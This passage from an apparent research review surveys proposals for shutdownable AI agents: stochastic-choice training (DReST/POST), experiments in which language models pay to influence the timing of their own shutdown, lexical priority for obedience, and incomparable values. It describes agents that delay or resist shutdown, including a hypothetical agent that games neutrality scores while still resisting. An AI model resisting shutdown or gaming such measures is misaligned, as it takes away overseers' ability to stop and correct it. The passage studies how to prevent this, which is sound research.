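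Thornley et al. ran the first tests, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, on simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can delay their own shutdown. These agents learned to be useful and neutral. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural-network agents and language models, and tested them on tasks they hadn't seen. In the updated version of this work, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the grid agents were 11% or 17% more useful than agents with an ordinary reward, depending on the learning algorithm. Four language models became highly neutral and stayed close to maximum usefulness.

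In a harder test, language models could pay to influence when shutdown would happen, an option they hadn't encountered in training. In an earlier version of the experiments, training roughly halved the average probability that they did so, from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on 59% of prompts for the untrained Qwen model and 1% for the trained one. This is encouraging evidence that the training generalizes, but a model that pays 30% of the time is still far from neutral, since a neutral agent would never pay.

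There is also some doubt about what DReST teaches. An agent could choose a length at random when it starts, plan carefully around it, and then treat anyone who might press the shutdown button early as a threat to the plan. It would score well on neutrality and still resist shutdown. An agent that satisfied POST at every moment wouldn't do this, so whether DReST prevents such resistance depends largely on whether training produces POST itself or only random choices at the start.

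Thorstad thinks that neutrality gives up too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin before an early shutdown, or 100 coins if it delays the shutdown. An ordinary agent collects 100, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and collects 50.5 on average. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score because it did as well as possible at each length. Thorstad compares this way of scoring to arguing that you should never pay taxes because you will be richer for not having paid, whether or not you go to jail. That argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness.

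How much this matters depends on the job. The laboratory's assistant has very little to lose by being neutral if the staff decide when it runs. A robot on a remote planet that has to protect its own power supply could lose a lot. Neutrality is meant to make the agent forgo some of the benefits of running longer, so such a loss isn't by itself a defect.

Thorstad also objects that the theorem doesn't show that agents will resist when people ask them to stop. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing might be harmful, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes may also dislike disobedience in itself, which violates Thornley's condition about tampering with the button. These are good reasons not to treat the theorem as a prediction about every capable agent. But the argument from evidence works only while the agent thinks people may know something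 it doesn't. POST is more useful as protection when the agent no longer thinks so.

### Giving shutdown absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues argue that a safe assistant needs both uncertainty and incomplete preferences, and that shutdown requires departing further from standard utility theory. They treat the shutdown problem as an assistance game in which each option also specifies how the robot responds to an instruction.

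They begin with a robot whose preferences about the instruction are independent of its preferences about the task. Its utility is then the sum of a task score and a score for shutting down or staying on. Shutting down is worth the same whether or not anyone asked for it, so the robot can't learn to stop when told to stop and continue when told to continue unless the value of shutting down depends on the instruction.

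That still isn't enough if obedience has a finite value. Suppose the laboratory's assistant gets 50 points for obeying a shutdown command. It will disobey whenever it expects continuing to be worth more than 50 additional points, and raising the reward only raises the threshold. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give obedience lexical priority, which means the assistant first compares options by whether they obey the command and considers the task only to break ties. No finite number of points on the task can then compensate for disobedience. Such preferences are "non-Archimedean", meaning that some differences in value are infinitely larger than others.

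This solves the problem in their model, where the robot knows whether an option obeys the command. In practice, almost everything an agent does slightly changes the probability that it will obey some later command. An assistant that always puts obedience first would have to give up any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of disobedience by one in a billion. A designer could make the assistant ignore differences below some limit, but many small differences might then add up to a large one. Lexical priority therefore works best for a clear command that the agent has already received.

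### Values without a common measure

Averaging, maximin and inverse reward design all assume that people have a utility function, even if the machine doesn't know what it is. *The Specification Trap* rejects this assumption, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. On this view, there are no correct weights for the machine to learn, however much evidence it has.

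The disagreement affects how an assistant interprets what people tell it. Suppose the laboratory's biologist says that no sum of money equals the samples in value, but also doesn't think that saving them would justify unlimited spending. An assistant with a prior over exchange rates will treat this as a vague report of some rate, ask again, and attribute any variation in the answers to error.

One response is to let the machine learn several utility functions and leave options unranked when these disagree. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, a person has two hidden utilities and may decline to choose between two options. The person keeps both an option that scores 9.5 and 3.1 on the two utilities and one that scores 9.1 and 8.9, because each is better on one utility. From 100 choices of this kind, a learning algorithm recovered both functions, up to changes that don't affect any choice.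 Most training of language models on human preferences can't do this, because it requires people to pick a winner every time.

*The Specification Trap* argues that this only postpones the problem. A content moderation system may keep separate scores for free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy, but it eventually has to leave a post up or take it down. It must then weight the scores implicitly, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person, and people can't judge every case.

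This is a serious objection to the idea that incomplete preferences tell a machine what to do, but a weaker one to using them at all. The unanimity rule still eliminates doing nothing and lowering the thermostat, so the laboratory's manager only has to choose between scheduling and the power cut. If nobody is available, the assistant can treat doing nothing as the default and take the best option that improves on it under every candidate objective, which is scheduling. The designer has to choose that default, but doesn't have to say how much money a ruined sample is worth.

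An agent that makes several arbitrary choices in a row can end up with an option that every candidate objective ranks below one it gave up. The assistant could plan to schedule the heating, switch to the power cut because the two are unranked, and then switch to the thermostat because that is unranked against the power cut, even though both candidate objectives rank the thermostat below the original plan. It can avoid this by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Its choices would then depend on what it was offered earlier, so its designers would have to test it on sequences of decisions as well as single ones.
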